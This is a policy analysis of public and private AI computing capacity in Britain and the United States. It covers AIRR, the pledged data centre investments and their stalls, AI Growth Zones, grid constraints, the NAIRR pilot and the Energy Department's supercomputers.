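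The estimated growth rate is much better supported than the estimated level of demand. A rise from 33–40 billion hours to 1.1 trillion in five years means that demand roughly doubles each year. In McKinsey's medium scenario, the power that AI needs grows by about 40% a year between 2024 and 2030. If chips also do 40% more work per watt each year, compute comes close to doubling annually. This rate is slightly cautious by world standards, since Epoch AI finds that the AI capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Two teams with very different methods therefore agree on how fast Britain's need is growing, although their estimates of its size differ by a factor of ten. A planner could reasonably use the growth rate, but should not use the estimate of hours to decide how large a power station needs to be.

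### What the 15% can mean

The 15% that Technopolis attributes to national programmes cannot be a share of the 33–40 billion GPU-hours of demand it estimates, because that would be 5–6 billion GPU-hours a year. Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million, and Dawn adds 9 million if its Intel chips are generously counted as H100s. Together they could supply about a hundredth of those 5–6 billion hours, or less than 0.2% of the total estimated demand. Britain's other public machines are too small to make up the difference.

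The calculation also fails when worked backwards. If 57 million hours were 15% of the total, the whole country would need only 380 million hours a year, or about 43,000 H100s. Those would need roughly 60 MW, an eighth of the AI capacity McKinsey estimates Britain already has.

More probably, the 15% is an average of survey answers in which every respondent counts the same. If a research group gets all its computing, 10,000 hours, from AIRR and a company rents 10 million hours from Amazon, averaging their answers gives national facilities a 50% share, though they supply only 0.1% of the hours. The average is a good way to learn how many groups depend on public machines, but multiplying it by a national total can give a badly wrong estimate of the hours those machines supply.

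Measured by hours, Britain's public provision is far below normal, but the 15% figure can obscure this, partly because it is close to the public share worldwide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the public sector's share of the performance of AI supercomputers worldwide at under 20% in 2025, and industry's share at 80%, up from 40% in 2019. The gap between public and company machines is unlikely to close soon, since the leading company machines were growing 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold.

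### Who gains from the spending

The government has to buy public compute from a small number of suppliers, most of them very large. Davies and Vipra (2025) warn that schemes like AIRR could strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. Their study, *Computing Commons*, was written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of technology. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in several countries and held two discussions with academics and campaigners.

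They argue that public spending on Nvidia machines brings the company future customers as well as the purchase price. Nvidia's chips need its own software, CUDA, so a student who learns on a public Nvidia machine will write code for Nvidia chips and may want the same chips in later jobs. Davies and Vipra see a different risk when the state pays for time on commercial clouds, as it would with the planned AIRR Cloud. This needs no new building and can start quickly, but it may simply subsidise the largest cloud companies.

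They do not conclude that governments should stop, but they want ministers to keep industry lobbyists away from compute strategy, use purchasing to support a wider range of suppliers and consider attaching conditions to users' access. They also advise governments to provide other resources alongside the chips, so that organisations with little expertise can benefit.

AIRR's defenders can point to the start-ups and other small companies that use it. In the podcast *Node to Node*, McIntosh-Smith says that most users come from AI research and development, but that many now work in such companies, doing things that "they just couldn't have done otherwise". The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* also argues for opening Isambard-AI beyond universities. Both accounts come from the operators, but the access rules support them, since Rapid Access excludes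 large firms. Start-ups that train their models on Isambard-AI also avoid paying Amazon or Google for that computing.

The government has also bought from a wider range of suppliers. Zenith is the first AIRR system to use AMD chips, and it runs software from StackHPC, a small British company, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). Researchers who write code for Nvidia, Intel and AMD chips can switch between suppliers more easily.

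Zenith is a better answer to the charge of favouring Nvidia than to the charge of favouring large companies. The UK government lists five corporate partners in AIRR (AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia), all of them big American firms. Most of the money has still gone into an Nvidia machine, since Isambard-AI cost six times as much as Zenith. The suppliers' involvement is also growing. Zenith opened alongside the Sovereign AI Innovation Lab, a public-private research initiative at Cambridge that, despite its name, has two American partners, AMD and Dell.

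AIRR's access conditions fall short of what Davies and Vipra suggest. The two main ones concern where the work happens and which country benefits. The published rules do not oblige a firm that gets 20,000 free hours to share its model, data or code, although such a rule would put off some of the start-ups the government wants to help. Their advice on purchasing may have had more effect, since ministers have adopted a similar approach. The 2030 supercomputer is to include £400 million of specialised chips, more than the government has spent on all of AIRR's machines so far, and British designers can compete to supply them.

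## Private data centre investment promised to Britain since 2025

On 16 September 2025, two days before Trump and Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, the British government announced that technology companies would invest £31 billion. It also said that Nvidia and its partners would install 120,000 chips across the country, 22 times as many as Isambard-AI has. By December 2026 the announcement's two best-known projects, a supercomputer at Loughton in Essex and OpenAI's Stargate UK, had both stalled. Builders were at work on others, including one in Lanarkshire.

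### What the companies promised

The UK government press release *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* gives sums for seven companies that total £31.4 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The government attributed the money to American firms, but the total exceeds £31 billion only if it includes AI Pathfinder, a British company.

Much of the promised money is not meant for computing power. Microsoft's pledge covers running costs as well as construction. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) puts the capital spending at half the total, or about £11 billion. Google's £5 billion includes research and engineering, and Salesforce's £1.4 billion is partly for research teams. Excluding Microsoft's running costs, Salesforce's pledge and a small pledge from Scale AI, at most £19 billion is left for data centres and their equipment.

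| Company | Promised in September 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion in 2025–2028, including a supercomputer at Loughton | Reported to have left Loughton; the wider programme has two years to run |
| Google | £5 billion over two years | Opened a data centre at Waltham Cross when it made the pledge; the rest is due by September 2027 |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion, partly for a site in Scotland with DataVita | DataVita is building in Lanarkshire |
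| Salesforce | £1.4 billion by 2030 | Not yet due |
| AI Pathfinder | More than £1 billion, starting in Northamptonshire | No completion date in the announcement |
| BlackRock | £500 million for data centres | No completion date in the announcement |
| OpenAI, with Nscale and Nvidia | Stargate UK: up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, perhaps 31,000 later | Paused in April 2026 |
| Blackstone | £10 billion for a campus near Blyth, outside the £31 billion | Has planning permission |

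Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out the chips in them, had pledged £2 billion for the Loughton site. Microsoft was to fund a machine there with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips, and Nscale expected to open it by the end of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that a Guardian journalist who visited in March 2026 found the site in use as a scaffolding yard. In October the Telegraph and the BBC reported that Microsoft had pulled out. By then Nscale had learned that the site would get no grid power until the 2030s. It says it is still committed to Loughton and is looking for another source of electricity.

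Microsoft and Nscale still do business together. In April Microsoft agreed to rent another 30,000 chips from Nscale at Narvik in Norway, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). This makes the grid, rather than a dispute between the companies, the likeliest reason for leaving Essex, although the Telegraph gave no reason.

Stargate UK was tentative from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* said the company "will explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips, meaning it would consider renting them. Public bodies then made this sound firmer. The North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* told residents that the first phase "will see OpenAI take up to 8,000 GPUs".

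On 9 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing Stargate UK. Kirkwood counts the project among the abandoned pledges, but OpenAI promised to go ahead once regulation and energy costs allow, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that the complaint about regulation concerned copyright and that OpenAI gave no timetable.

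Those reasons are probably incomplete. OpenAI had also discussed renting the Narvik capacity that Microsoft took, but did not sign there either, even though data centres in Norway cost about a tenth less to run than those in London. Bloomberg notes that the company was cutting its spending plans before listing its shares.

The best evidence of construction comes from Lanarkshire, where CoreWeave's partner DataVita is expanding one data centre and building a second. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) reports that five lenders are providing £300 million, and quotes DataVita's managing director as saying that work is well advanced and "every megawatt is contracted". These are the developer's own claims, but banks examined the project before lending. The state's National Wealth Fund guarantees £202 million of this, so taxpayers carry much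 of the risk. The £300 million is less than 4% of the £8 billion in private investment that the Scottish government expects in the area.

An investment can also be real without producing a new building. CoreWeave's earlier pledge of £1 billion, in 2024, was supposed to bring two new data centres, but none followed, according to the Guardian investigation summarised in Briefly's *Missing money, shipped chips and a 350,000% profit*. Much of the promised investment consists of Nvidia chips that a company ships to Britain and rents out. An assessment of compute should count those chips whether or not they are in a new building, but an estimate of what Britain earns from them should exclude the purchase price, because most of that goes to Nvidia.

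### What an AI Growth Zone gives a site

Under the Roadmap, AI Growth Zones were meant to attract private data centres. Councils, regional authorities and companies can apply for a zone, with no closing date, according to the UK Government's *AI Growth Zones (open for applications)*, so a developer can put forward its own land. There are five zones so far: Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire.

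*Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for MPs, lists two main benefits: a faster grid connection and lower energy bills. The government also helps with planning and supports investors.

Designation as an AI Growth Zone does not grant planning permission, which developers still need from the council or, for some large schemes, from a minister. It also does not secure a customer. Cobalt Park in North Tyneside was already part of a zone when OpenAI paused Stargate UK there. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* notes that the government's planning reforms cover only English authorities. In Scotland and Wales, the government can only work with the devolved governments.

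Early planning figures from South Oxfordshire, which includes Culham, show no sign of a rush to build. The district granted eight relevant planning permissions in 2023, five in 2024 and one in 2025, the year Culham became the first AI Growth Zone, according to a freedom of information request reported in Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. One district's figures for one year can't show that the policy failed, since large projects take years to prepare.

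Sites outside the zones can now get some of the same help. In October 2026 the government published a Data Centre Covenant, a voluntary set of tests on matters such as environmental standards and local skills. "Strategic" data centres that pass get quicker grid connections, and "exceptionally strategic" ones may run on-site gas turbines or other generators while they wait to be connected.

### How the North East got its £20 billion

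When the government announced the North East zone in September 2025, it said the zone could attract up to £20 billion on top of Blackstone's £10 billion. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption asked about the £20 billion under freedom of information law. DSIT replied that the figure was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, according to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a critical account by a writer who advised Spotlight on its report.

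An analyst can make such an estimate even if no investor has committed money, by taking the power the site could supply, subtracting what existing plans would use, and multiplying the remainder by a cost per megawatt. The result depends heavily on the cost chosen. Ofgem's figures imply an average project cost of about £9.5 million per megawatt, which probably excludes the chips. At that price, £20 billion would pay for 2.1 GW, about the total capacity of Britain's data centres today. Adding H100s at the £36,000 each that DSIT has quoted raises the cost to roughly £35 million per megawatt, so £20 billion would pay for less than 0.6 GW.

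Later documents also present the £10 billion as more certain than the original press release did. In that release, Blackstone's European chairman called it "projected investment". The UK Government's *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched* says Blackstone has "already committed" the money, and the North East Combined Authority's *AI Growth Zone prospectus* tells investors that "this is already real".

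The zone did not create the project. Ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the designation, and no more were planned.

The promise of 5,000 jobs has a similar history. A government release in September 2024 had promised more than 4,000. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked where the figure came from, ministers named Northumberland County Council as the source, according to Foxglove (2026). EuropeanPowell writes that DSIT later acknowledged to Foxglove that the job estimates came from the developer. DSIT also scaled down the North East figure to produce an estimate of 3,400 jobs for Lanarkshire. Clark and colleagues estimate that the £10 billion Blyth campus would have 400 permanent on-site jobs, or £25 million of investment per job.

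### What holds the projects up

Grid access has held these projects back more visibly than any other constraint. Developers apply for a connection and join a queue. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the demand covered by connection offers rose from 41 GW to 125 GW, and data centres made up at least 80 GW of it. The total is more than three times Britain's average electricity demand, so developers cannot seriously intend to build all of it. A place in the queue makes land more valuable, and a developer planning one project can apply at several sites.

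In July 2026 Ofgem proposed that large data centres pay a deposit of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a grid connection offer. For a 100 MW project, that would be between £24 million and £71 million. The developer would get the money back when the site started drawing power, but would lose it if the project left the queue early. This should deter developers who have land but no finance. It would not have saved the Loughton project, where the developer wanted the power but the network could not deliver it in time.

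Electricity is also expensive in Britain. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank cited by Clark and colleagues, found that powering a data centre there costs four times as much as in the United States and more than in other European markets. The Roadmap's figures showed a much smaller gap in total running costs, so the price of electricity matters mainly to companies like OpenAI that can train their models anywhere.

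Planning has become easier in England, where councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. Developers can also ask the Secretary of State to decide their application instead of the council. A draft national policy would set the threshold for that route at 100 MW of IT load, according to EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026). A cross-party committee of MPs began examining the draft on 4 December 2026. It plans to ask about grid capacity and the draft's presumption in favour of consent at its first hearing on 7 December, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of the draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026).

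The Blyth campus and Elsham Tech Park, which RGS's *AI Data Centres in the UK* describes as the country's largest planned AI campus, both have planning permission. Permission is therefore not the scarcest requirement, though local opposition could change that. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* found that 84% of ministers' meetings about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both after deciding to designate their areas. Spotlight on Corruption wants a pause on new zones and AI data centres until strict criteria exist. Residents who learn of a project after ministers have backed it are likely to fight it at the planning stage, so the lack of consultation may delay developers.

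Nscale is a neocloud, a firm that borrows to buy AI chips and repays the loans by renting out the chips. Lenders want such firms to have a long contract with a rich tenant. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts, according to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). Nscale lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million, and its flagship Norwegian site was six months late, with 6.4 MW running out of a planned 30 MW. Investors were already nervous, and shares in CoreWeave, another neocloud, fell 25% in one week that October. A firm in this position can hardly afford to build a British data centre before it has a tenant.

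Chip supply has not been the stated cause of any of these delays, but it depends on American permission. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries but exempted Britain and 17 other close partners. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. After the American export controls of June 2026 briefly cut off two of Anthropic's models, a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could remove access to key technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). Controls on chips would act more slowly than controls on models, because machines already installed would keep running.

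### Discounting the announcements

A planner estimating how much compute Britain will have in 2030 can weight each project by how likely it is to be running by then. A working data centre counts in full. One with finance, a customer and builders on site might count for 80%, and one that has only been announced for much less.

Nvidia's 120,000 chips are a good test because Loughton and the full version of Stargate UK account for 54,040 of them. The weights here are illustrative.

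| Chips | Announced | Weight | Counted for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton (no grid power until the 2030s) | 23,040 | 10% | 2,300 |
| Stargate UK (paused) | 31,000 | 10% | 3,100 |
| All other sites | 65,960 | 50% | 33,000 |
| Total | 120,000 | | 38,400 |

The discounted total is about a third of the number of chips announced. Raising the weight for the other sites to 80% gives 58,000 chips, or just under half. If neither stalled project is running by 2030 but all the remaining chips arrive, the total is only 55% of the announced number.

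Even the full 120,000 chips would have drawn only about 240 MW, or 4% of the 6 GW that the Roadmap forecast Britain would need by 2030. This assumes about 2 kW per chip, including its share of the servers and network equipment.

Applying the same weighting to the grid queue gives a result that depends heavily on the assumed completion rate. If developers complete 5% of the 80 GW they have requested, Britain gains 4 GW of connections, and if they complete 10%, it gains 8 GW. McKinsey applied a similar discount in its forecast for DSIT, but the total in the September 2025 press release is a sum of pledges at full value. The government could improve on both by publishing a list of projects with the stage each has reached, and checking after a few years how many at each stage had opened.

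### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee announced an inquiry into Britain's computing infrastructure on 23 November 2026. Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026) reports that the committee will ask:

- how robust private investment commitments are, and how risky it is to rely on projects that nobody has started building
- whether Britain is short of infrastructure, or whether businesses and researchers cannot get access to what exists
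- what "sovereign" AI capability means, and which parts of it Britain should build, share with partners or buy
- whether public computing programmes are large enough, and how they should fit with commercial services
- how electricity costs, grid connections, planning, skills and supply chains limit construction, and what it does to the environment and nearby communities
- whether new kinds of computing could change what the country needs

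The committee held its first hearing on 24 November and is taking written evidence until 15 January 2027. It can ask companies and officials in public for contracts and connection dates, but it cannot approve or fund anything. Nobody has yet compiled those contracts and dates for the 2025 pledges.

### Relying on American companies

The first argument for relying on American companies is financial: they account for nearly all of the £31 billion, while the Roadmap set aside up to £2 billion for public compute over five years. Investors also bear most of the loss when a commercial project fails. British ownership would not bring independence, since Nscale is British and still depends on American chips and two American customers. Who owns a data centre also matters little to an ordinary business that wants to run a chatbot.

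The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) calls dependence on overseas technology providers a weakness that adversaries could exploit, and finds the government "worryingly comfortable" with its reliance on a few large suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. Other MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to make the government publish a strategy on the risks of overseas technology in critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026).

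Both sides tend to treat the promised capacity as if it existed. Judging by Loughton and Stargate UK, a more basic difficulty is that a company with sites in many countries will put its chips wherever it can get power soonest and most cheaply. British ministers could not have held Microsoft or OpenAI to their announcements. This is tolerable for commercial use because customers can rent capacity abroad.

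Hospitals, defence and public research are in a weaker position because some of their data cannot leave the country and their work cannot stop if a supplier withdraws. The government could sign contracts that reserve capacity for them in Britain and penalise companies that pull out. It would still need some computers of its own, since a contract with an American company cannot override an order from the US government.

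## The US National AI Research Resource and the Energy Department's supercomputers

American academics are also short of computing power, even though most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program led by NSF, gives researchers time on existing machines at universities, national laboratories and companies, but it is still small. The Energy Department buys supercomputers for its own work in science, energy and nuclear weapons, and outside scientists can apply for part of the time on them. It owns three of the five fastest machines in the Top500, and in October 2025 it announced much larger ones with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle.

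### How the task force sized the NAIRR

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress asked for a plan for the NAIRR. NSF and the White House science office appointed a task force of 12 experts to write it. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) found that the computing power and data for leading AI research had become concentrated in large companies, rich universities and national laboratories, and that academics were leaving for industry as a result. One task force member worked for Google, as did one member of the British panel.

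About 2,000 American computer science academics had published at least one AI paper since 2016. The NAIRR Task Force planned for many more users than that, because it included students and scientists in other fields. It measured capacity in hours on a server with four GPUs:

- 50,000 users × 1,000 hours ≈ 50 million server-hours a year, within a target of 48–60 million
- 48–60 million hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 5,500–6,800 servers
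- 5,500–6,800 servers × 4 ≈ 22,000–27,000 GPUs running all year

Capacity would triple by the end of the second year, to serve 150,000 users with 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs.

Each user's share is 4,000 GPU-hours, between a third and two-thirds of what the RETFound eye-scan model needed. Alternatively, the first-stage system could serve 25,000 users and 40 teams a year, with each team training a model as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That leaves roughly 2.5 million GPU-hours per team. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which A100s running at 40% of peak speed would complete in 700,000 GPU-hours. The allowance is therefore generous, unless the task force assumed older chips.

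The NAIRR Task Force worked out the budget separately, from past spending. It took one agency's investment in advanced computing between 2016 and 2021, raised it to allow for requests beyond capacity, and got just over $1 billion for 19,000 users, or $53 million per thousand. It then proposed $2.6 billion over six years:

- $2.25 billion for computing, data and training resources
- $370 million for an organisation to run the system
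- $30 million for outside evaluation

The funding looks low for the planned capacity. At $53 million per thousand users, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people, and serving 150,000 would cost $8 billion. Falling chip prices could close much of the gap. Spread over the full capacity, the $375 million a year comes to between 50 and 70 cents per GPU-hour, which is low but plausible. The plan also assumed that an average NAIRR user would need no more computing than a typical user of existing research supercomputers, although AI projects often need more.

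A majority of the task force proposed NSF as NAIRR's administrative home. Senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy, and an independent organisation would run the system day to day. Each agency would pay for some of the machines. This was meant to stop any one agency from favouring its own researchers, but it also meant that NAIRR would reach its full size only if Congress gave several agencies money for it.

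### The pilot and its donated machines

The plan included a quick pilot on existing machines, which NSF launched in January 2024. Fourteen federal agencies take part, including the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Defense Department. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts 28 private-sector contributors, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The contributors donate computing time, credits for using their models, software or training.

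*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that by the spring of 2025, 266 projects had used agency resources and 172 had used industry resources, with some using both. Individual donations can be fairly small. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, had promised one million GPU-hours on H100s, which is about what 114 of those chips supply in a year.

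Donors can also stop giving. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause" in January 2026, while those from Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were still available.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the speed of the pilot's first six government-funded resources at 3.77 exaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision. It equated this with 5,000 H100s, which implies about 750 trillion operations a second per chip, the speed of a slower version of the H100. The same capacity equals about 3,800 standard H100s. More seriously, 87.5% of it came from one ageing machine, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which was due to close that October. The other five resources together equalled fewer than 500 standard H100s.

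NSF has since bought newer chips for the pilot, including 208 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips for the University of Illinois, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. By January 2026, the federally funded machines on Dahan and colleagues' list had 1,360 H100-class chips and about 900 A100s, in total about a tenth of the task force's first-stage target. Together these chips are equivalent to roughly 1,650 H100s, less than a third of Isambard-AI's capacity. Researchers outside the pilot also use many of these machines.

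### How a researcher gets time

Suppose a biologist at a state university in Ohio wants to train a model that recognises crop diseases. If she has never used a supercomputer, she can first apply for a start-up project, which lasts up to three months on one machine. Reviewers decide within two weeks. She can use the start-up project to estimate how many GPU-hours the full project will need.

For the main project, a researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages that includes the calculation behind the request. Review rounds happen about once a month, and at least two reviewers read each proposal. They judge whether the method is feasible, the team is ready to start and the project needs the pilot's resources.

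A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the approved projects to machines. It may grant less than an applicant requested or offer a different machine. Applicants who request only government-funded resources can keep their proposals hidden from the companies. All applicants should receive a decision within three months, and those who are awarded time have a year to use it.

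The pilot is free, but unlike AIRR users, its users must make their research products openly available. Teachers can also apply. Dahan and colleagues give the example of a class of 150 students that needs 3,000 GPU-hours for a two-week final project.

During the pilot, every NAIRR user must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. In a joint team from Boston and Leeds, the Leeds researchers therefore could not use the American award. The Technology Prosperity Deal left this question of access to the two programmes. The task force had wanted to leave international cooperation until NAIRR was fully running.

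### Projects served and requests unmet

The pilot made its first awards, to 35 projects, in May 2024. Of these, 27 used machines funded by NSF and eight used the Energy Department's, according to NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions work on deepfake detection, AI safety and medical diagnosis. By April 2025 the pilot had approved 350 projects from more than 600 requests, and by September 2026 it had supported more than 800.

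The approval rate of nearly 60% understates the shortage, because a project counts as approved even if it gets only a fraction of what it requested. The number of GPU-hours requested is a better measure. OpenMined, a non-profit partner in the pilot, reports in *One Year In* that researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours by early 2025. The H100s and A100s on the January 2026 list could supply about 20 million a year if they were used only for the pilot, so the first year's requests would take about five years to fulfil.

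Even if applicants had asked for three times what they needed, a larger set of machines than the pilot had at the time could not have met those needs in a year. Donated cloud time helps, but Voltage Park's million hours would have met only 1% of the requests.

The pilot has been less successful at spreading access. OpenMined reports that 69% of requests came from the most research-intensive universities, 22% from other universities and colleges, and 5% from non-profits. These are requests rather than awards, so reviewers can't have caused the imbalance. Staff at a small college may lack the time or experience to prepare a convincing estimate of GPU-hours.

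### NAIRR's standing in 2026

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but it continued to take applications. On 1 September NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). The centre will run the website where researchers apply, coordinate the providers, train users and take over suitable parts of the pilot.

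NSF offered a single award of $35 million for this work, according to NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The task force budgeted about $60 million a year for the equivalent organisation, so $35 million would have lasted about seven months. The award also does not pay for new computers, which were by far the largest item in the 2023 plan.

Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, and President Trump asked for $4 billion for 2027. In April 2026, a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion for 2027, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). Even that would be a 20% cut, and NAIRR would have to compete for money with all the other research NSF funds.

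NAIRR has more support in Congress than those figures suggest. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the programme in law. The bill then had to pass the full House and the Senate, and it would not by itself provide money. Jay Obernolte, a Republican supporter of the bill, was also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader AI bill. According to Roll Call (2026), their draft combined NAIRR with a legal basis for the American AI testing centre and limits on state AI laws. Including NAIRR in a larger bill may help it pass, but the dispute over state laws could also block that bill.

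Some states are already helping to pay for AI computing capacity. Utah, its main university, a family foundation, HPE and Nvidia are sharing the $50 million cost of an "AI factory" with 264 Nvidia H200 chips. In *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot*, Atkins, Miller and Cuma (2026) expected it to be fully working by the autumn. NSF also plans regional hubs that would combine money from governments, industry and charities.

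### The Energy Department's machines

The Energy Department's Aurora supercomputer, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has 63,744 Intel GPUs, while Britain's Dawn has 1,024 from the same family. The department's largest machines already running were built for both simulation and AI, while most of the newer ones are mainly for AI. For machines not marked as running, the dates are those the department and its partners gave when they announced them in 2025.

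| Machine and laboratory | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | About 37,600 AMD MI250X | Running |
| Aurora, Argonne | 63,744 Intel Max GPUs | Running |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | About 44,500 AMD MI300A | Running, mainly for nuclear weapons work |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | Planned for early 2026 |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned for the first half of 2026 |
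| Doudna, Lawrence Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Planned for late 2026 |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Delivery planned for 2028 |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Announced without an opening date |

Nvidia advertised a combined 2,200 exaFLOP/s for Equinox and Solstice. Divided among 110,000 chips, that is 20 petaFLOP/s each, which a Blackwell chip reaches only at 4-bit precision with sparsity. At 16-bit precision without sparsity, the two machines would reach about 275 exaFLOP/s, an eighth of the advertised figure. That would still be around 50 times the speed of Isambard-AI measured the same way.

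In the past the department normally bought its supercomputers outright from manufacturers. Frontier cost about $600 million. The department announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD, using public and private money, for Lux and Discovery. The department provides the site, the companies provide machines and capital, and both use the computing power. Oracle is a partner in Equinox and Solstice as well as Lux.

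This can be much faster, because a company that already has chips on order can install them without waiting for a full government purchase. Lux was due a few months after its announcement. But a chip count no longer shows how much computing the public gets. If companies used half of Solstice, for example, government scientists would have the equivalent of 50,000 chips and would depend on the terms of a commercial contract.

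Private capital has not removed the need for public money either. The president's 2027 budget request recommended $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to the newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. These are probably the seven machines announced in October 2025, five at Argonne and two at Oak Ridge. The request, which was only a proposal to Congress, would also have cut the budget of the department's Office of Science, which runs both laboratories, by 13%.

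### The Genesis Mission and its list of computers

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Energy Department aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. It is to connect its supercomputers, scientific datasets and automated laboratories in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Scientists would use the platform to train models on the government's data, and AI agents would help plan and run experiments.

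The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. Within 90 days, by 22 February 2026, the department had to identify the federal computing, storage and networking available for the mission. Within 270 days, by 21 August, it had to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one challenge.

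The 90-day list is the closest thing in the order to a national assessment of compute. It was to cover the Energy Department's supercomputers and cloud systems, and any computing resources industry partners could make available. The department also had to identify further partnerships or upgrades that would help.

The list is useful for running a programme, since an official who wants to train a fusion model needs to know which machines have free time. It is less useful as a measure of national capacity because, under the order, it covers only what is available for the mission. A company's chips count only if the company offers them, and a supercomputer that is busy with weapons simulations may count for little. The order also did not require the department to publish the list, and it set no common unit, so officials could easily add Aurora's 64-bit speed to Solstice's 4-bit speed and get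 a meaningless total.

In December 2025 the Energy Department signed memoranda with 24 organisations that wanted to contribute, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the same companies donate to NAIRR. Like the Technology Prosperity Deal, the order depends on money that Congress approves separately, but the department could start with the laboratories, staff and working machines it already had.

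### Who gets time and who pays

NAIRR is meant for people whose universities cannot afford enough chips. The Energy Department allocates time on its supercomputers to work that advances its missions or makes good use of a very large machine.

| | NAIRR pilot | Energy Department's open science machines | New partnership machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets time | US-based researchers and teachers, and some small firms | Laboratory staff and outside scientists from any country | The department and its company partners |
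| How they get it | Short proposal and matching | Peer review, or selection for a departmental programme | Terms agreed with the partners |
| Who pays | NSF, other agencies and donors | The department | The department and the companies |

The labels "open" and "mission-led" can mislead British researchers. They already use INCITE, the Energy Department programme that allocates up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora, but they are not eligible for NAIRR, the programme meant to widen access. INCITE is for projects that need a very large machine, so it does not help a small British team whose model runs on eight chips.

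The Energy Department is also part of both routes, because it contributes machines to the pilot. These were not always easy for newcomers to use. Projects on Summit had to need at least a fifth of the machine, according to CSET, and few first-time users have work on that scale. Argonne's AI Testbed suits smaller experiments and has several unusual kinds of chip that researchers can compare.

### Small beside the companies, and whether it matters

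CSET concluded in 2024 that the pilot had a fraction of the computing power that companies were using to train large models. The computing time then allocated to projects on its machines totaled 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. The Energy Department's planned machines are closer in scale to those of companies, but even Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s, a sixth of the computing power of the Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

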